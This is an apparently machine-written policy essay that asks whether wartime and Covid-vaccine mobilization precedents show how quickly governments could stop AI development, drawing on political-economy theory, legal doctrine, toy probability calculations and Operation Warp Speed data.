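# Fast mobilization and fast prohibition: what crisis precedents show about how quickly governments can act

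## What is compared and how speed is measured

Governments in a crisis try to do two different things quickly. In fast mobilization, a government gets goods, services or research produced quickly, mainly by paying for them or ordering firms to make them. In fast prohibition, it causes a lawful private activity to stop or shrink quickly. Operation Warp Speed is a standard example of mobilization. Through it, the United States signed contracts for Covid-19 vaccines in 2020, months before trials had shown that any of them worked, and so paid vaccine makers to do more of what they already wanted to do. The government order of June 2026 against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is an example of prohibition because it instructed the company to stop an activity.

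People who worry about AI, and people who want more of it, often cite mobilizations to show what a government can do once it is frightened. The state looked asleep, the reasoning goes, and then it moved with astonishing speed, so it could do the same over AI. An objection to this reasoning has four steps:

1. The precedents that people cite are mostly cases of building.
2. Building and stopping draw on different powers and meet different resistance.
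3. An AI crisis would call mainly for stopping.
4. So the precedents are weak evidence about how fast a government would react in an AI crisis.

Governments may still be faster at stopping things than at building them, since an official can sign an order in an afternoon and a vaccine plant takes much longer to build. The conclusion is only that the example of a vaccine plant is weak evidence on the question.

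Premise 2 is mainly about who gains. Firms accept contracts because they profit from them, whereas a stop order harms a firm and gives it a strong reason to fight. That fight may begin long before the order. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) argues that AI companies have strong reasons to shape the economy and politics around them in ways that make action "after a wake-up moment harder rather than more manageable". Its title recommends funding research into making AI systems do what people intend instead, which is a retreat from prohibition to mobilization.

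Premise 3 is the weakest of the three. If criminals used an AI model to attack hospital computers or design a virus, much of the response would be repairs, vaccines and better defences, so the mobilization precedents would fit quite well. Even a halt requires building some new capacity, such as trained inspectors and monitoring equipment. The premise is strongest when the danger comes from continuing to train or run the AI systems themselves.

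### Who reasons from mobilization to AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the analogy its best-known form in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In the chapter "The Project", he predicts that the US government will have some form of national AGI effort by 2027 or 2028. He argues that, as with Covid and the Second World War, the country will seem asleep until "the government shifts into gear in the most extraordinary fashion". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set up and secure such an effort, credits him with taking the idea mainstream. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission soon recommended it formally in its 2024 report, which urged a "Manhattan Project-like program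 dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025).

Aschenbrenner's favourite example doesn't fit neatly under premise 1. He remembers late February and early March of 2020 as a time of despair, when almost nobody took the spread of the virus seriously. Within a few weeks "the entire country shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars". The shutdown meant stopping activity on an enormous scale, whereas for AI he mostly expects building, with trillions going to chips and power and a giant computing cluster built in record time.

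In his account, restraint would come about differently. He expects the leading AI companies to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a national effort, perhaps on the terms that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Defense Department. A chain of command would then decide whether to delay a training run by three months. He doubts that regulation could keep up, and thinks the task will be "more like fighting a war". This is a serious answer to premise 2, because a state that already directs an activity doesn't need to prohibit it. But the state would first have to gain control of companies whose owners may not want to give it up, which again raises the question of how fast a government can act.

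These projects are usually measured by cost. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's claim that at their peaks the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today. These figures give a sense of how much a government will pay for something it badly wants, but they don't show how long it would need to get a company to switch its machines off.

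Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want nearly the opposite outcome but appeal to the same war. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI smarter than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone, and that states must halt the work worldwide. Their proposal is entirely a prohibition. States would gather the advanced chips that train AI into places where foreign observers can monitor them. It would be a crime to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 outside that monitoring, or to publish research that makes AI training more efficient. If a country insisted on building a forbidden datacenter, other countries would destroy the datacenter by cyberattack, sabotage or airstrike.

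Yudkowsky and Soares's evidence that the world could halt AI is largely a tally of wartime production and expense. The Allied powers mobilized some 60 to 80 million people and deployed 600,000 aircraft and 200,000 tanks, at a cost of about $6 trillion in today's money. A halt to AI, they write, "would not be even 1 percent as costly". The comparison is a strong reply to the objection that a halt would cost too much. It is an argument about will, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reads the book's use of history in much the same way. His review describes it as mining events from the Wright brothers to Chernobyl for lessons about human attitudes. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that if everyone believed a sixteenth of what the two of them believe, "there would be international treaties within the month", and the production and cost figures don't support that timeline.

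They also cite precedents other than the war. Both point to the long effort against the spread of nuclear weapons, and in *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, Soares adds a peacetime case. States banned chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer healed. These are precedents for stopping, so premise 1 fits the two of them less well than it fits Aschenbrenner. They are also slower and less complete than the wartime precedents. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a BusinessWorld column on proposals to pause AI, recalls that the United States proposed international control of nuclear research in 1946 and the Soviet Union refused. The treaty that limits which states may have nuclear weapons came into force in 1970, twenty-four years later. The ban on biological weapons followed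 in 1975, but the Soviet programme continued.

Bateman, who has taken part in talks on limiting cyber operations, told Soares that such arrangements very often fail because of problems with monitoring and enforcement. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong similarly complains, in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider*, that the book's proposals don't seriously engage with enforcement or historical analogues. The reviewer partly retracts this in a footnote that mentions chemical weapons and the ozone layer.

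The objection does not apply to some users of the analogy, because they want to build something and are comparing one building effort with another. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, considers a new Manhattan Project infeasible and proposes Warp Speed as the precedent instead. The government would set targets, fund research and coordinate computing power to produce an automated researcher that fits ten years of AI progress into one. Laye is "certain that in one year, with the right coordination and effort," the country would have it, though that certainty is open to doubt.

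A separate objection is that AI may not resemble the bomb. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* says that Aschenbrenner "leans hard on the Manhattan project", which had one difficult step that a government could guard. AGI might be more like a general input that thousands of firms use in thousands of products. If so, a government that wanted to stop it would have to act against far more firms.

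This inference predates the AI debate. The environmental writer Lester Brown concluded from the American conversion to war production "within a matter of months" that a country "can restructure the economy quickly if convinced of the need to do so". His conclusion depends heavily on the country being convinced, as does that of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Cases that are both

Requisition and rationing are each partly mobilization and partly prohibition. In a requisition, the state takes private property for public use, normally with compensation. When an army requisitions a ship, for example, it gains the ship and the owner's trade with it ends the same day. In rationing, the state limits how much each person may buy, usually to free supplies for something else. The Allies rationed food and construction materials, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and millions of people had to consume less so that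 armies could have more. Both are evidence that a government can restrict private activity quickly. But these restrictions served a building effort that had wide support, and the people under them could see what they were giving things up for.

Proposals about AI also combine mobilization and restraint. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* would have the government own highly secure data centers, which is mobilization. It would also bring the heads of the leading AI companies together to disclose their plans in confidence and "forestall the present arms-race dynamic", which is at least a soft form of restraint. It makes sense to time the two parts of a mixed case separately, since funding may take a week and restraint a year.

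Governments sometimes stop a project without a legal order. Soares mentions Stuxnet, the computer virus that the United States and Israel reportedly used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme. That was a covert attack on another state's project, so it falls outside fast prohibition, and its speed is weak evidence of how a government would deal with a company under its own laws.

### Three measures of speed

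"How fast did the government act?" can mean at least three things. Order time runs from the event that prompted action to the issue of the order or contract. Effect time runs from then until the activity stops or the goods arrive. Durability is how long a stop order holds before a court, a legislature, the executive (the president or ministers and their departments) or evasion ends it.

In an invented case, a company sells a portable heater with a faulty valve. On 1 March an engineer warns the product-safety agency in writing that the valve can fail. On 1 June a heater kills somebody for the first time. The agency's laboratory confirms the fault on 1 July, and on 4 July the agency orders all sales to stop. The last shop complies on 18 July. On 1 September a court suspends the order.

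The effect time is 14 days, and the order lasted 59 days. The order time is 3 days if measured from the laboratory result, 33 from the death and 125 from the letter. All three figures are correct, so an admirer of the agency can quote 3 days and the dead customer's family can quote 125.

Suppose the government also bought 100,000 safe heaters on 4 July, and they arrived on 4 October. The order time is the same as for the ban, but the effect time is 92 days, so the ban took effect much faster. The purchase was more durable, because by October the ban had been gone for a month and the new heaters were still keeping people warm.

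In the real precedents, the measured delay depends just as much on the starting event. In Aschenbrenner's account of the atomic bomb, Albert Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, and a committee formed. The physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. The order time is more than two years counted from Einstein's letter, nine months counted from the British conclusion, and close to zero counted from December 1941. Aschenbrenner acknowledges the delay and expects the government to be "incredibly late and hamfisted" over AI too. The speed he admires comes after officials agree that the threat is real.

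For AI, the choice of starting event could matter more than any other part of the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superhuman AI would give "a fair warning and time to respond". If they are right, an order time is useful only if it is measured from the engineer's letter rather than from the first disaster.

### The legal terms

An agency is a government body to which a legislature has given a particular job and some powers, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides what medicines companies may sell. A stop order is a binding instruction, in any legal form, to cease or suspend an activity. Standing authority is a legal power to issue stop orders that exists before the crisis begins. The heater agency could act three days after the laboratory result because it had standing authority. Without it, the agency would have had to wait for a new law or ask a court to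 stop the sales, and that time would have counted towards the order time.

In judicial review, a court examines what a government body has done. The judges ask whether the law gave the body the power to act as it did, whether it followed the required procedure and whether it gave adequate reasons. They aren't supposed to ask whether they would have made the same choice.

An injunction is a court order that forbids or requires an act. An agency that lacks the power to stop a company can seek an injunction against it, and the injunction then serves as the stop order. A company can also seek one to keep the agency from enforcing an order. A stay suspends a government measure, or another court's ruling, while the case goes on. In the heater case, the court granted a stay on 1 September, which allowed sales to resume while it decided whether the agency was wrong.

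Since a full case can take years, that temporary ruling matters a great deal. An American court asked for a stay generally weighs how likely the challenger is to win the case, whether the challenger would meanwhile suffer harm that no later judgment could repair, how a stay would affect other people, and where the public interest lies. A company that wins a stay within weeks can therefore keep selling heaters for two years, even if it then loses the case. Government contracts are also challenged in court, usually by a losing bidder, but in those cases the winning bidder supports the government.

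Even if a company loses in court, the order can still end or go unenforced. The legislature may repeal the agency's power, a new minister may withdraw the order, or the heaters may be sold at market stalls that no inspector visits. Durability is measured up to the first of these events.

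## Theory: why stopping may be slower than building, or faster

*Special Interest Politics*, a section of an OpenStax economics textbook, gives the example of a rule against air pollution that would cost ten large companies $8 million each and be worth an average of $10 to each person in the United States. The rule would cost $80 million in total and bring benefits of about $3.4 billion. The ten companies would probably still lobby harder than the 340 million people, because $10 is too little for most people to write to a senator about.

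The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a large group with a common interest may never organize. People get clean air whether or not they campaigned for it, so each of them can leave the campaigning to others. An industry of a few firms organizes more easily because each firm has enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist. Olson cites an index of American lobbying organizations from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 represented business. His extreme case is a single large firm facing a rule that affects only itself, a "group of one" that can act without waiting for others to join. An AI company that receives a stop order addressed to it alone is in that position.

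The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the burden and who gains. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982), a review of Wilson's book on the subject, describes the four types. In majoritarian politics, the whole public both bears the burden and gains, while in interest-group politics small groups do both. In client politics, a small group gains and the whole public bears the burden. In entrepreneurial politics, a small group bears the burden and everybody gains, and some energetic person has to mobilize a public whose members each have little reason to act.

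The vaccine contracts of 2020 were partly client politics, since taxpayers paid and a few firms profited, and partly majoritarian, since nearly everyone hoped for a vaccine. Few people had a reason to fight them. A ban on a profitable product is usually entrepreneurial politics. Legislators who support a spending bill can also win over a doubtful colleague by placing a factory in that colleague's district, while the sponsors of a ban have nothing similar to offer.

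Wilson's scheme works best when people know whom a policy will hurt. DeLong repeats another scholar's question about the common case in which nobody knows. A halt to AI may well be an example, because it could ruin the leading developers or protect them from newer rivals. Paul Quirk, who studied under Wilson, objects in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) that the scheme ignores whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, which he thinks is the most important thing to know about an issue in a polarized period.

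Environmental law does not fit Olson's model well. In *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), Melnick notes that American reformers forced firms to spend enormous amounts on pollution control, even though the firms were organized and most of the people breathing the air were not. He considers the model "not so much wrong as seriously incomplete". He explains the reformers' success partly by the fact that campaigners such as Ralph Nader learned to threaten legislators with normally inattentive voters, and partly by the fact that some firms gain from a restriction. American makers of chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying chemicals that Soares cites as a precedent, endorsed the treaty against them once they saw that they could profit from it, but they were slow to do so, and Congress eventually taxed the windfall away.

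Olson himself saw a limit to the power of small groups. An industry is powerful on an issue that only it cares about, but less so on one that divides the whole nation, because other large organizations then join in. A stop order after an AI disaster would be a national issue, but a technical rule about AI training proposed in a quiet year probably wouldn't.

### Vetoes, property and procedure

A government willing to overrule the losers may still need several bodies to agree. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, uses the term "veto players" for the people or bodies who must all agree before a policy can change. A new American law needs the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of both chambers override a veto, whereas a new Greek law needs only the parliament. Change is harder when there are more veto players and when they want very different things.

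Suppose policy on some activity lies on a line from 0, no regulation, to 100, a total ban, and present law stands at 30. Each veto player has a favourite point and accepts any change that brings the law closer to it. A player whose favourite is 20 accepts only points between 10 and 30, and a player whose favourite is 50 accepts only points between 30 and 70. No change suits both, so the law stays at 30 however strongly the second player wants a stricter one. If a disaster then moves the first player's favourite from 20 to 45, that player accepts anything between 30 and 60, and a much stricter law becomes possible, though still nothing near a ban. How quickly a new law passes therefore depends on persuading the most reluctant veto player, and extra enthusiasm among the others doesn't help.

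Vetoes can hold up an appropriation in the same way as a new ban, because both require passing a law. In his later book, *Veto Players* (2002), Tsebelis gives the example of budget deficits. Countries with many veto players keep the deficits they are used to, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland. Because vetoes make existing policy hard to change, they help keep a lawful, unregulated activity that way. But if a statute already lets an agency suspend the activity, vetoes make that power hard to remove, and the agency can use it without new agreement from the veto players.

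Tsebelis also expects judges and officials to be more independent in countries with many veto players, because the legislature can't easily pass a law to overrule them. In the United States, this independence helps agencies that want to use an old statute to stop a company, as well as courts that want to block those agencies.

Property rights constrain a government more when it stops an activity than when it builds something. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a chance to answer. It also forbids taking private property for public use without just compensation. Neither rule obstructs a contract, because the firm has consented to it. But a firm ordered to stop may demand evidence and a hearing, and occasionally compensation. American courts don't usually make the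 government pay when it merely forbids a harmful use of property, but they may if the restriction goes far enough, and the firm can litigate whether it does.

The government's burden is lighter in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. A licensing requirement shifts the burden to the firm, which has to justify its activity to get permission.

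Procedure can slow an agency whether it is trying to build something or stop it. Caputo (2026) argues that as American agencies became too technical for Congress and the courts to follow, procedural requirements piled up in response, and that these "ossify capacity" without giving elected bodies real control. The requirements slow purchasing offices as well as inspectors. But a government can rerun a purchase that a court finds faulty, with a short delay in getting the goods, while a dangerous activity can resume the same day a court stays the order against it.

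### One success or complete compliance

Mobilization has another advantage, which comes from how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished several ways they can produce a public good, meaning something everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide it. Under the best-shot rule, only the best effort counts. If six laboratories look for a vaccine, one success is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, the worst effort sets the level for everyone. If six landowners each build a stretch of sea wall, the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

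Suppose that six vaccine projects each have a 50 percent chance of success and that the result of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six fail is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that a government orders six firms to stop, and each is 95 percent likely to comply. The chance that all six comply is

0.95⁶ ≈ 74%.

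The government is therefore more likely to get at least one working project out of six, each with a 50 percent chance of success, than to get all six firms to comply when each one nearly always does. To match the 98 percent chance that a project works, each firm would have to be 99.7 percent likely to comply.

Both calculations assume independence, which is unrealistic. Vaccine projects, for example, may all aim at the same part of the virus. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that this target is wrong and every project fails, but each project's overall chance of success is still 50 percent. Each project then has a 62.5 percent chance if the target is right, and the chance of at least one success is 0.8 × (1 − 0.375⁶), or about 80 percent. If the projects all succeed or all fail together, that chance is only 50 percent.

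Firms' decisions are also linked. Firms watch one another and take similar legal advice, and an argument that convinces one may convince them all. If all six always decide alike, the chance that all comply rises from 74 to 95 percent. Links can't lower that chance below 70 percent, because when each firm has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one of the six refuses is at most 30 percent. Links can therefore reverse the comparison, from 98 percent for building and 74 percent for stopping to 50 percent for building and 95 percent for stopping.

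A worse possibility is that one refusal leads the other firms to stop complying. Each firm might be 95 percent likely to comply on its own, but unwilling to stay shut while a rival trains a better model. All six would then still comply in 74 percent of cases, but none would in the other 26 percent.

Hirshleifer was more hopeful about weakest-link situations than these figures might suggest. A landowner who neglects the sea wall floods his own house, so he has a reason to match his neighbours, whereas under the best-shot rule volunteers are tempted to leave the work to somebody else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed the theory's predictions when the subjects moved in turn. When they chose simultaneously, they got only part of the way to the ideal result. The landowner's motive carries over to AI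 only if a firm believes that the danger would reach the firm itself. A firm that thinks the danger is imaginary will mostly see the profit in continuing while others stop.

Whether a ban is a weakest-link problem depends on the danger. Sandler (2006) applies Hirshleifer's scheme to counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and finds that the way individual efforts combine can change the policy implications profoundly. If six makers of faulty heaters receive a stop order and five obey, most homes become safer, so total compliance is a better measure of the ban than the worst offender's behavior. The weakest-link rule fits a danger that one firm can cause by itself, such as the superhuman AI that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

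### What can make a stop fast

The weakest-link rule also applies inside a building project. A vaccine plant needs filters, vials, trained staff and freezers, and a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. If a project needs six such inputs and each is 95 percent likely to arrive on time, the chance that all six do is 74 percent, the same as for the six firms. Paying for several projects protects a government against the failure of one, but each project still needs all of its inputs.

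An order to stop an activity needs no factory or supply chain, and it can take effect in minutes. American stock exchanges, for example, halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. They did so on four days in March 2020. The halts could happen quickly because regulators had approved the rule years earlier and a few exchanges controlled the trading.

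Full compliance becomes less likely as the number of firms grows. If 100 firms are each 95 percent likely to comply, again independently, the chance that all of them comply is below 1 percent. If all 100 depend on one supplier, the government can order that supplier to stop deliveries, and then only one firm has to obey. Licensing can also help, because it gives officials a list of everyone in the business and a permission they can withdraw.

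Officials may also prefer stopping things to letting them continue. Wilson thought that regulators often wanted above all to avoid a catastrophe, and DeLong explains that what counts as a catastrophe varies between agencies. A drug regulator dreads approving a medicine that deforms babies, and worries less about patients who die while a good medicine awaits approval. The board that used to regulate American airlines dreaded the bankruptcy of a major carrier. An agency that most fears approving something harmful will stop things readily, while one that most fears the bankruptcy of a major company will hesitate. It could therefore matter a good deal whether a legislature gave power over AI to a safety agency or to a department that promotes industry.

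### Emergency power

Some legal scholars think that legal and political obstacles largely give way in a real emergency. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) compares the US government's responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. Both times, Congress delegated large new powers to the executive. Posner and Vermeule explain this with the ideas of Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist and Nazi Party member who thought that legislatures and courts could not keep up with events in a modern state. In Lawfare's *The Executive Unbound, Pandemic Edition*, Posner restates their broader view that checks and balances have given way to an administrative state under a president whom Congress, the courts and the states constrain only weakly.

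If that is right, a frightened president could stop a company about as easily as pay one. But the best-known measure of 2008 was a payment, and the banks that hoped to receive it had no reason to fight it. The Treasury asked for about $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets, with broad discretion over how to do it. The House of Representatives rejected the plan on 29 September, share prices fell sharply, and Congress passed a revised version on 3 October.

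A ban on short selling from the same weeks is a better test. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. On 19 September the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share markets, announced a ban on short selling the shares of about 800 financial companies. Congress had given the commission emergency powers long before, so the ban needed no vote and took effect immediately. In this crisis, at least, the government could stop an activity faster than it could spend money, although the ban lasted less than three weeks.

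Critics doubt that the executive is so unconstrained. Skeel (2013) finds that Posner and Vermeule's theory only partly explains some puzzles of the financial crisis, and pays more attention to how the executive and Congress influence each other. The first House vote is an example of this influence. The theory also fits the Covid pandemic rather badly, because in many countries courts examined the restrictions, legislatures wrote new laws, and regional governments resisted national ones.

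American courts have often deferred to the president and Congress at the height of a crisis and asserted themselves once the urgency had passed. A government that relies on this deference can expect to issue stop orders quickly and later lose some of them in court. Menon (2026) proposes designing emergency powers to allow swift action "without sacrificing legitimacy", which might make the orders last longer. But someone has to design those powers before the emergency, when few voters are interested.

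### What an AI crisis would require

The objection to the mobilization precedents also depends on premise 3, the claim that an AI crisis would call mainly for stopping. The table lists five possible crises and the measures a government might want on each side. In the table, "model weights" means the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough computing power can run the model.

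| Crisis | What a government might stop | What it might build or repair |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a commercial AI model to break into hospital computers | The criminals' access to the model, or the whole service | Software patches, restored hospital systems |
| Thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model | Any servers running the copy, if investigators can find them | Defences against whatever the copy can do |
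| An AI system acting with little supervision attacks other computers | The system, or the data centre where it runs | Clean machines, restored services, better monitoring |
| Somebody uses AI to design a virus | The model's help with biology, sales of synthetic DNA | Tests, vaccines, protective equipment |
| A company is training a model that officials consider too dangerous to exist | That training run and similar ones elsewhere | Inspection teams, equipment to monitor chips |

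Even a crisis that mostly calls for repairs requires stopping the cause early, because a hospital that restores its computers while the attack continues may have to restore them again. But an AI system may be technically hard to halt even in a known data centre, and stopping becomes less useful as copies of a model spread. An order to the developer does not affect stolen weights on a machine in another country, so by then a government may have to rely mostly on defences.

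A dangerous training run is different because there is no damage to repair yet. If officials believe that no defence would work against the finished model, they have to prevent its completion. Premise 3 is sound for this kind of crisis, which is the one Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but it is too strong as a general claim about AI crises. In many of them, governments would need to stop something in the first hours and build over the following months. The mobilization precedents would then be good evidence about the building but poor evidence about the initial stop.

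Building and stopping can also interfere with each other. If thousands of businesses and hospitals depend on a model, switching it off causes an outage, and a government may want a substitute ready before it gives the order. The shutdown would then hurt the model's customers as well as its maker, so resistance could be much broader than in Wilson's case, where a small group bears the losses and everyone benefits.

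### Four predictions

These mechanisms suggest that stop orders should be faster and last longer under four conditions, which often occur together. Drug regulation, for instance, combines a licence with fairly few manufacturers and, sometimes, very visible victims, so the quick withdrawal of one drug can't show which condition mattered. Cases with only one of the conditions are more informative.

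1. *Standing authority exists.* An agency that already has the power to act doesn't have to wait for every veto player, so the order time should be shorter. The order should also survive longer in court, because the government can point to a statute that allows it. If governments have stopped things just as quickly by passing new laws, this prediction is wrong.

2. *The actors are few.* Officials know where to find them, and fewer of them have to comply, so the effect time should be shorter. The prediction is shakier for durability. By Olson's reasoning, a handful of large firms is also the kind of group that organizes most easily to get an order lifted.

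3. *The losers receive compensation.* A firm that gets paid has less reason to sue, lobby or cheat. Agreeing on the sum could delay the order, though, unless the government promises payment first and settles the amount later. The benefit should appear mainly in durability.

4. *The harm is visible.* Deaths on the evening news can move the most reluctant veto player, and they turn an industry's private quarrel into a national question. But public attention fades, and a stop that works removes the harm from view. Melnick describes a 1955 study by Marver Bernstein, who found that most regulatory laws came out of brief moments of intense agitation, after which the agencies gradually surrendered to the firms they regulated. Visible harm should therefore be a better guide to how quickly a government issues an order than to how long the order lasts.

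## Case histories of mobilization: Operation Warp Speed and wartime production

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 as a partnership between its defence and health departments. It aimed to deliver 300 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. On 11 December, 210 days after the announcement, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized a vaccine for emergency use, and Americans began to receive it three days later. No earlier vaccine had been developed and authorized in the United States nearly as fast.

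Two audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, explain much of how this happened. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) deals mainly with the science and factories, and GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) deals mainly with contracts and the supply of doses.

### How Operation Warp Speed bought time

Officials backed six vaccine candidates at once, two on each of three technologies. Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making one of the virus's proteins into a person's cells. Janssen and AstraZeneca delivered similar instructions inside a harmless virus, while Sanofi and Novavax injected the protein itself. Only the protein technology had produced licensed vaccines before. Spreading the money across technologies protected the government in case a shared flaw made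 every vaccine of one type fail. By the end of March 2021, the FDA had authorized three of the six, and Sanofi's candidate hadn't yet entered its large final trial.

Vaccine makers normally finish one stage of testing before they pay for the next, because the later stages cost much more and the early ones often fail. During the pandemic they overlapped the stages. Every company that began its final trial did so before it had finished its first small one. One company told GAO that it reviewed data for three weeks before moving to the last stage, a step that would normally have taken six months. Companies also started large-scale manufacturing while the trials were still running, so they risked producing large quantities of a vaccine that didn't work.

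Most of the time saved was therefore waiting time. Companies ordinarily wait to limit their losses, and the government gave them much less reason to wait by taking on part of the risk. It had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021.

In April 2020 the health department awarded Moderna $430 million for clinical trials and other development work. In August the Defense Department ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and agreed to pay in instalments as Moderna reached milestones, without waiting for FDA authorization. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by 31 January 2021, which it did six weeks early.

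Pfizer, by contrast, took no American money for development. In July 2020 it agreed to sell the government 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, or $19.50 each. The government would pay only after the FDA had approved the vaccine, and only as Pfizer delivered the doses, so Pfizer would have borne the loss if the vaccine had failed. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December, a week before Moderna's. The company that depended least on the programme was therefore authorized first, although Pfizer did have a guaranteed buyer and BioNTech had support from the German government.

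In return for government money, the other five companies let officials into their factories and agreed that if they abandoned their vaccine, another manufacturer could make it for the government. Pfizer agreed to neither condition. So a government can sometimes buy access to a company's operations when it might have to fight for that access as a regulator.

However, payment gave the government very little power to stop anything. Moderna's contract allowed the Defense Department to issue a "stop-work order" for up to 30 days, but according to GAO, if Moderna kept working, it simply couldn't claim extra payment for the work. The company could presumably have kept its production line running at its own expense, which a stop order in the sense used here would forbid.

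Vaccine supply lagged behind authorization. By 31 January 2021, nearly halfway from the first authorization to the 31 March delivery deadline, companies had released 63.7 million doses, or 32 percent of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna had contracted to provide by then. By 27 March the government had distributed about 180 million doses, and officials expected to have enough for every adult by the end of May. Operation Warp Speed's effect time was therefore about seven months measured to the first authorized vaccine, and roughly a year measured to enough vaccine for the adult population.

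Shortages caused part of the delay. One factory waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week before the pandemic. The government used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets it make suppliers serve particular customers first, and by December 2020 it had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine makers. Other buyers of the same supplies might have to wait longer, so even this programme restricted private trade a little. In the Second World War, the government began with similar priorities and eventually closed whole lines of business.

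### What came before May 2020

Work on COVID-19 vaccines began four months before the effort was named Operation Warp Speed. Researchers had the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and companies began the first human trials in March. By the end of April the health department had made awards to Janssen, Moderna and Sanofi. The first authorization came seven months after the program was named, but about eleven months after researchers had the sequence.

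The research behind the vaccines began long before the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to RNA could prevent a violent immune reaction to it, which removed one of the main obstacles to using RNA as a medicine. In October 2013 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds speculative military research, awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. Janssen had already used its harmless virus for an Ebola vaccine. One of the six companies decided it didn't need separate animal safety studies for Covid because it already had more than ten on its technology.

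Scientists also knew which part of the virus to target. SARS and MERS, caused by two related coronaviruses, had led to deadly outbreaks from 2002 and 2012, and researchers had studied the spike protein these viruses use to enter cells. By 2017 they had found a way to hold the protein in the shape that best prepares the immune system. Pfizer and Moderna both used that method in their vaccines.

This limits what the 210 days can prove. Money and urgency quickly turned well-prepared research into a product, but they can't be relied on to produce the research itself. HIV still has no licensed vaccine, despite ample funding and four decades of scientific attention. Proposals for an Operation Warp Speed for AI, such as Laye's, would face the same difficulty. A government could probably pay to scale up a method of making AI systems safe quite fast if somebody has already found one, but the analogy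 with Covid is much less encouraging if nobody has.

### Aircraft and ships

American war production also took years to build up. In May 1940, as the German army advanced through France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 military aircraft a year. Annual output didn't pass 50,000 until 1943. The table uses wartime government statistics from ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, which include some Canadian aircraft that the United States paid for. The heavy bomber figures include very heavy bombers, such as the B-29.

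| Year | Military aircraft | Growth on the year before | Heavy bombers | Trainers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | | 61 | 2,731 |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2 times | 319 | 9,376 |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5 times | 2,618 | 17,632 |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8 times | 9,616 | 19,942 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1 times | 16,334 | 7,578 |
| 1945 (to August) | 45,377 | | 6,706 | 1,309 |

Aircraft production grew fastest in 1941, although the United States was at peace until Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December. But nearly half the aircraft built that year were trainers, which are relatively simple to build. Factories made only 319 heavy bombers in 1941 and did not reach 16,000 a year until 1944. After Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt asked for 60,000 aircraft in 1942 and 125,000 in 1943. Output was enormous but reached only 79 percent of the first target and 68 percent of the second.

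More workers and better methods both helped raise aircraft production. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944) reports that employment in the industry rose from under 100,000 in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943. Monthly airframe output per employee also rose, from 21 pounds in January 1941 to 96 pounds in May 1944.

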